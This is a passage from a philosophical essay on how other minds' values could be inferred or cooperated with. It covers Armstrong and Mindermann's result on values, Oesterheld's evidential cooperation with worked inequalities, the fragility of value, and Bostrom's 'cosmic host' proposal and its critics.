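In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a mind's behaviour would not settle such questions. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a set of values and a "planner", which is whatever turns those values into actions, mistakes included. At least three explanations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

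- The mind wants to do exactly what it does, and never makes a mistake.
- The mind wants to do anything except what it does, and always fails.
- The mind wants nothing, and its planner produces the actions out of habit.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out. Let K be the length of the shortest program that reproduces the mind's behaviour in every situation. No explanation can be much shorter than K, because running the planner on the values also reproduces the behaviour. Each of the explanations above is barely longer than K, because it needs only that program and a short instruction, such as "value whatever this program does".

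The true explanation can therefore be simpler than these by only a small fixed amount. It is probably more complex, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. For the same reason, the theory that people want pleasure and are fairly good at getting it is hardly simpler than the theory that they want pain and are fairly bad at getting it.

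People still work out what other people want, usually without much trouble. When a chess player loses her queen and groans, we conclude that she wanted to keep it. When Tversky's student noticed the cycle in their choices and said it must be a mistake, we could take this as a sign that the student wanted to be consistent. We assume that groans and admissions mean what they would mean if we made them. This assumption usually works because the observer and the person observed have similar brains and upbringings. Davidson's interpreter makes a more general assumption of this kind when she supposes that a stranger's attitudes mostly fit together.

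We would have less evidence about the values of a stranger mind. An alien might make a sound like a groan when it was pleased, or make no sound that depended on whether it had succeeded or failed. Asking it what it wanted would help only if we could already interpret its answers. If it had evolved, we could assume that its habits had mostly helped its ancestors to reproduce, but that would not tell us what it valued. Humans evolved too, and people who use contraception are not failing at something they want. If the alien had been designed, we would lack even this clue unless we knew something about its designers.

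### Cooperation with minds that reason alike

We cannot observe and interpret the behaviour of a civilisation that no telescope will ever reach. Oesterheld's proposal is the fullest attempt to take such minds into account anyway. It starts from a thought experiment by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people receive the same letter. Each can either take $5 or give $2 to every other player, and they cannot communicate. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking the money. But each player ends up with $38 if everyone gives, and only $5 if everyone takes.

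Hofstadter argued that a player who knows the others think as she does should give, because she can expect them to reach the same decision. He called this superrationality. When he ran a game like this with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 took the money.

Oesterheld applies the argument to a universe, or a set of universes, so large that it contains many reasoners like us. If our gardeners do something for music in their part of the universe, that is evidence that distant musicians who reason the same way are doing something for gardens. The two groups don't communicate, and the musicians who benefit don't have to be the ones who build gardens.

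Many philosophers reject this reasoning. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what her action would cause, and the gardeners can't affect a place they can't reach. According to evidential decision theory, she should also consider what her action is evidence for. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the evidential one. If human philosophers disagree this much, we can't assume that other minds would agree on a decision theory. Oesterheld replies that they don't all have to agree, because in a large enough universe the argument could still matter even if 99.99% of agents reasoned differently.

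### How similar the reasoning has to be

In the simplest case there are only two agents. Each can keep a benefit *c* for herself or give the other a benefit *b*. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates if she does, and P(C|D) the probability that the other cooperates if she doesn't. By evidential reasoning, she should cooperate when

P(C|C) × *b* > P(C|D) × *b* + *c*,

which simplifies to

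*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

If the two agents make the same choice 80% of the time, the difference between the probabilities is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit to the other agent must be more than 5/3 of what the helping agent gives up. The required benefit rises quickly as the agents become less alike. At 60% it must be more than 5 times what the helping agent gives up, and at 51% more than 50 times.

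This might seem to rule out cooperation with aliens, whose choices would match ours only slightly better than chance. But the calculation changes if many agents share each set of values and care about what happens everywhere. Suppose there are *N* other gardener civilisations and *N* musician civilisations. If one gardener civilisation helps musicians, this raises the probability that each of the other gardeners does the same by *s*, and the probability that each musician civilisation helps gardeners by *d*. Each act of help takes *c* from the helper's values and gives *b* to the recipient's. Gardens gain overall when

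*N* × *d* × *b* > *c* + *N* × *s* × *c*.

With a billion civilisations of each kind, and *s* and *d* both at one in a million, *b* has to be only 0.1% larger than *c*. So a weak connection is no obstacle to helping if the connection is about equally weak to both kinds. When *N* is very large, the condition is close to *b*/*c* > *s*/*d*. If the gardeners' choice is ten times stronger evidence about other gardeners than about musicians, *b* has to be more than ten times *c*.

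Oesterheld expects the two figures to be close, because agents can combine the same decision theory with very different values. In his example, 20 sadists play a game whose prizes are hours in which they may torture someone. The argument for cooperating works as well for them as for anyone else.

Finnveden is less sure in *Implications of ECL* (short for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", a later name for the proposal). He suspects that our decisions give us the most evidence about people who closely resemble us, and that shared values may be part of that resemblance. He tentatively estimates that a person's choice is at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share hers. He would be surprised if the argument gave aliens' values more than half the weight of our own. He thinks our choices are probably weaker evidence about machines than about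 evolved aliens.

These figures are guesses at quantities nobody knows how to measure. A tenfold error would change whether most exchanges were worthwhile, so the formulas are more useful for showing what the argument depends on than for deciding how much to cooperate.

### Five preconditions

Even agents who reason as we do could take part only if five things were true:

1. They care about the state of the world, and not only about their own experiences or actions.
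2. They care about what happens in places where other cooperators live.
3. Others can work out their values in enough detail.
4. Others have the power to promote those values. We couldn't help a species that cared only about its own kind if its bodies could not exist under our laws of physics.
5. Everyone does better by cooperating than by pursuing only their own values.

The first test is easier to pass than it seems. Someone who refuses to lie on principle may also want other people not to lie, and a distant cooperator could promote honesty for her sake. Many people would fail the second test, since they give much more to local causes than to distant ones.

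Transitivity isn't on the list, but Oesterheld assumes it when using Harsanyi's theorem to argue that all the cooperators should maximise one weighted sum. They could exchange simple favours without transitive preferences, because a favour only has to give the recipient something it prefers to what it would otherwise have had. The nomads could exchange favours in this way, but they have no utility function to add to the sum.

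### Guessing at alien values

The third precondition is the hardest to meet, and Oesterheld suggests two ways to approach it. One is to study what people value, especially people who accept superrational arguments. The other is to study the processes that produce values, mainly biological and cultural evolution, and predict what they would produce elsewhere. He recommends combining the two by starting with a value we observe in people, then asking whether evolution would favour it on most planets or whether it was an accident on ours.

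Minds on other planets are likely to value reciprocity, because returning favours can benefit any creatures that meet repeatedly. They are unlikely to share our loyalties to particular nations or scriptures, because hardly any of them would have heard of these. Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should give more weight to widely shared concerns, such as welfare and fairness, and less to local ones.

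Oesterheld also cites a 2013 psychology study in which Paul Bain and colleagues asked people how a change such as legalising marijuana would affect society in 2050. Their support for the change depended most consistently on whether they thought it would make others more caring and moral. Expected effects on crime, poverty and economic development mattered less. Oesterheld suggests that distant civilisations may likewise care most about whether we are kind, though he calls the evidence tentative. The study is very weak evidence about aliens, because its participants were humans thinking about the future of their own society.

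A related problem with the evolutionary method is that we usually notice a value because people have it, and can then nearly always think of a reason why evolution would favour it. Oesterheld warns against this, but he gives no worked examples of the remedy, which would be to predict values that nobody on Earth holds. Darwin's bees are one of the few attempts at such a prediction. Oesterheld's method is therefore better at eliminating candidate values than at finding new ones.

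The cooperators would also be an unusual sample of their species. They would have to be interested in abstract arguments with no everyday use, and some might be machines whose values differed from those of the species that built them. Oesterheld accepts that we know too little to take sides on most practical questions, so he recommends steps that would help under almost any answer, such as learning more about the subject and making sure better-informed successors can act on what they discover.

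Uncertainty about what distant strangers value reduces how much we should do for them, because we can promote values we understand more effectively than values we have guessed at. One could go further and argue that we should promote our own values, since we can only guess at everyone else's. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either, and that people on Earth already disagree about what matters. This is a good reason not to treat our values as typical.

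### Is value fragile?

Even a good guess about alien values might be useless if small errors matter enough. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile in this way, and uses boredom as an example. A powerful mind that had learned nearly everything people care about, but not that they dislike repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If alien values are equally fragile, someone who tried to promote them from a rough description might produce nothing that any alien wanted.

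Oesterheld accepts that human values are complicated, but he thinks some failures are much worse than others, and that a universe of repetitive happiness would still be far better than one full of suffering. He also points out that Yudkowsky was worried about machines that might not care about human values even if they understood them, whereas cooperators would already want to help and lack only information.

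His third reply, the most interesting, is that an engineer who builds a machine for human beings has to get human values right, but a cooperator can help any of a huge number of civilisations. If she aims at one set of values and misses slightly, she may satisfy another civilisation instead. Most near misses will satisfy someone if actual values form a continuous region, but few will if they form small clusters with empty space between them. Every possible set of values might be held by someone in an infinite universe, but this wouldn't help much if most sets were very rare.

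Finnveden suggests that we can avoid part of the problem because many more aliens might share our wish to prevent suffering than share our idea of a good life. On some views, a future is good only if it gets many specifically human details right, but a future full of suffering is bad whatever its details. In his illustration, ten times as many agents share the view about suffering, but their decisions are half as closely connected with ours, so preventing suffering becomes five times as valuable as before. This argument assumes that aliens would object to suffering in others, which needs support. Natural selection gives an animal a reason to avoid its own pain, but it need not make the animal care about the pain of others, as with Darwin's bees, which would see nothing wrong with killing their brothers.

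### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) starts from norms instead of individual values. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or whoever is running our world if it is a simulation. He thinks a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite and because we may be living in a simulation.

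Members of the host might come to share norms in several ways. Advanced societies might develop similar values, meet and negotiate, or predict one another's choices from afar and adjust their own, somewhat as Oesterheld's cooperators do.

Bostrom thinks we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The host might treat us better if we did. We might also owe it some deference, as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked him to, even if he is strong enough to close it. And if there are moral truths, beings who know far more than we do are more likely to have found them. He concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good citizen of this larger community.

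This resembles Parfit's hope of convergence, with actual civilisations in place of ideal reflection. But a critic writing in 2026 points out that the proposal depends on five assumptions, each resting on the one before. The civilisations have to be rational in some recognisable sense, and some of them have to be able to coordinate. They need stable preferences about the universe at large, those preferences have to give us a reason to act, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

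Some of the steps may be much less likely than that. An advanced civilisation might have no interest in what happens elsewhere, prefer to hide from others, or hibernate until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. If one member of the host were far stronger than the rest, its wishes would be commands rather than norms, and we would have prudential reasons to obey them but weaker moral reasons.

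Even if every member of a host had transitive preferences, the host as a group might not. Suppose three members rank three norms, A, B and C, as the adviser ranked her meeting places on three different days. Two members then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the host decided by majority, it would have no most preferred norm. It could avoid the cycle by using Harsanyi's sum, but then the members would have to agree on how much each of them counted. Bostrom allows that the host may be divided, and suggests that a newcomer could support norms that would help end the conflict. This is sensible advice, but a divided host gives us much less to defer to than a united one.

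The same critic ran some small tests to see whether a constitution, a written statement of the principles a language model should follow, could change a model's attitude to ideas like Bostrom's. Different families of models tended towards different positions, and the constitutions did not easily change their focus on human interests. The differences count slightly against the idea that minds converge easily, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. The tests are weak evidence about aliens or superintelligence, since a model trained on human writing would probably favour human interests anyway.

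### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much they require other minds to be like ours. The table starts with the least demanding.

| What we want to do | Shared logic | Transitivity | Completeness | Shared decision theory | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do a mind a favour | no | only between the favour and what it would otherwise have | no | no | no |
| Argue with it | a little | no | no | no | no |
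| Find a compromise with a set of utility functions | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Find a compromise with Harsanyi's sum | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Exchange favours with distant minds | yes | as for a single favour | no | yes, for some of them | no |
| Join Oesterheld's full compromise | yes | yes | yes | yes, for some of them | no |
| Defer to a cosmic host | yes | yes, for the host as a whole | only on the questions we face | if its members never meet | some overlap, or an agreement |

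Another mind needs to share our logic only if it has to reason with us or like us. We could include a slime mould in a compromise about an island without assuming that it could follow an argument. Roughly transitive preferences are enough for many of these purposes, because a few cycles among similar options rarely affect a choice between very different ones. Complete preferences matter mainly when we need a single answer, and a shared decision theory matters only when the minds can't communicate.

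These methods have little need to assume that distant minds share our values. If every distant mind that reasons like us also wanted what we want, Oesterheld's cooperators would have almost nothing to trade, though they might still need to coordinate. Their values must differ enough for them to gain from an exchange, but not so much that neither side can guess what the other would like.
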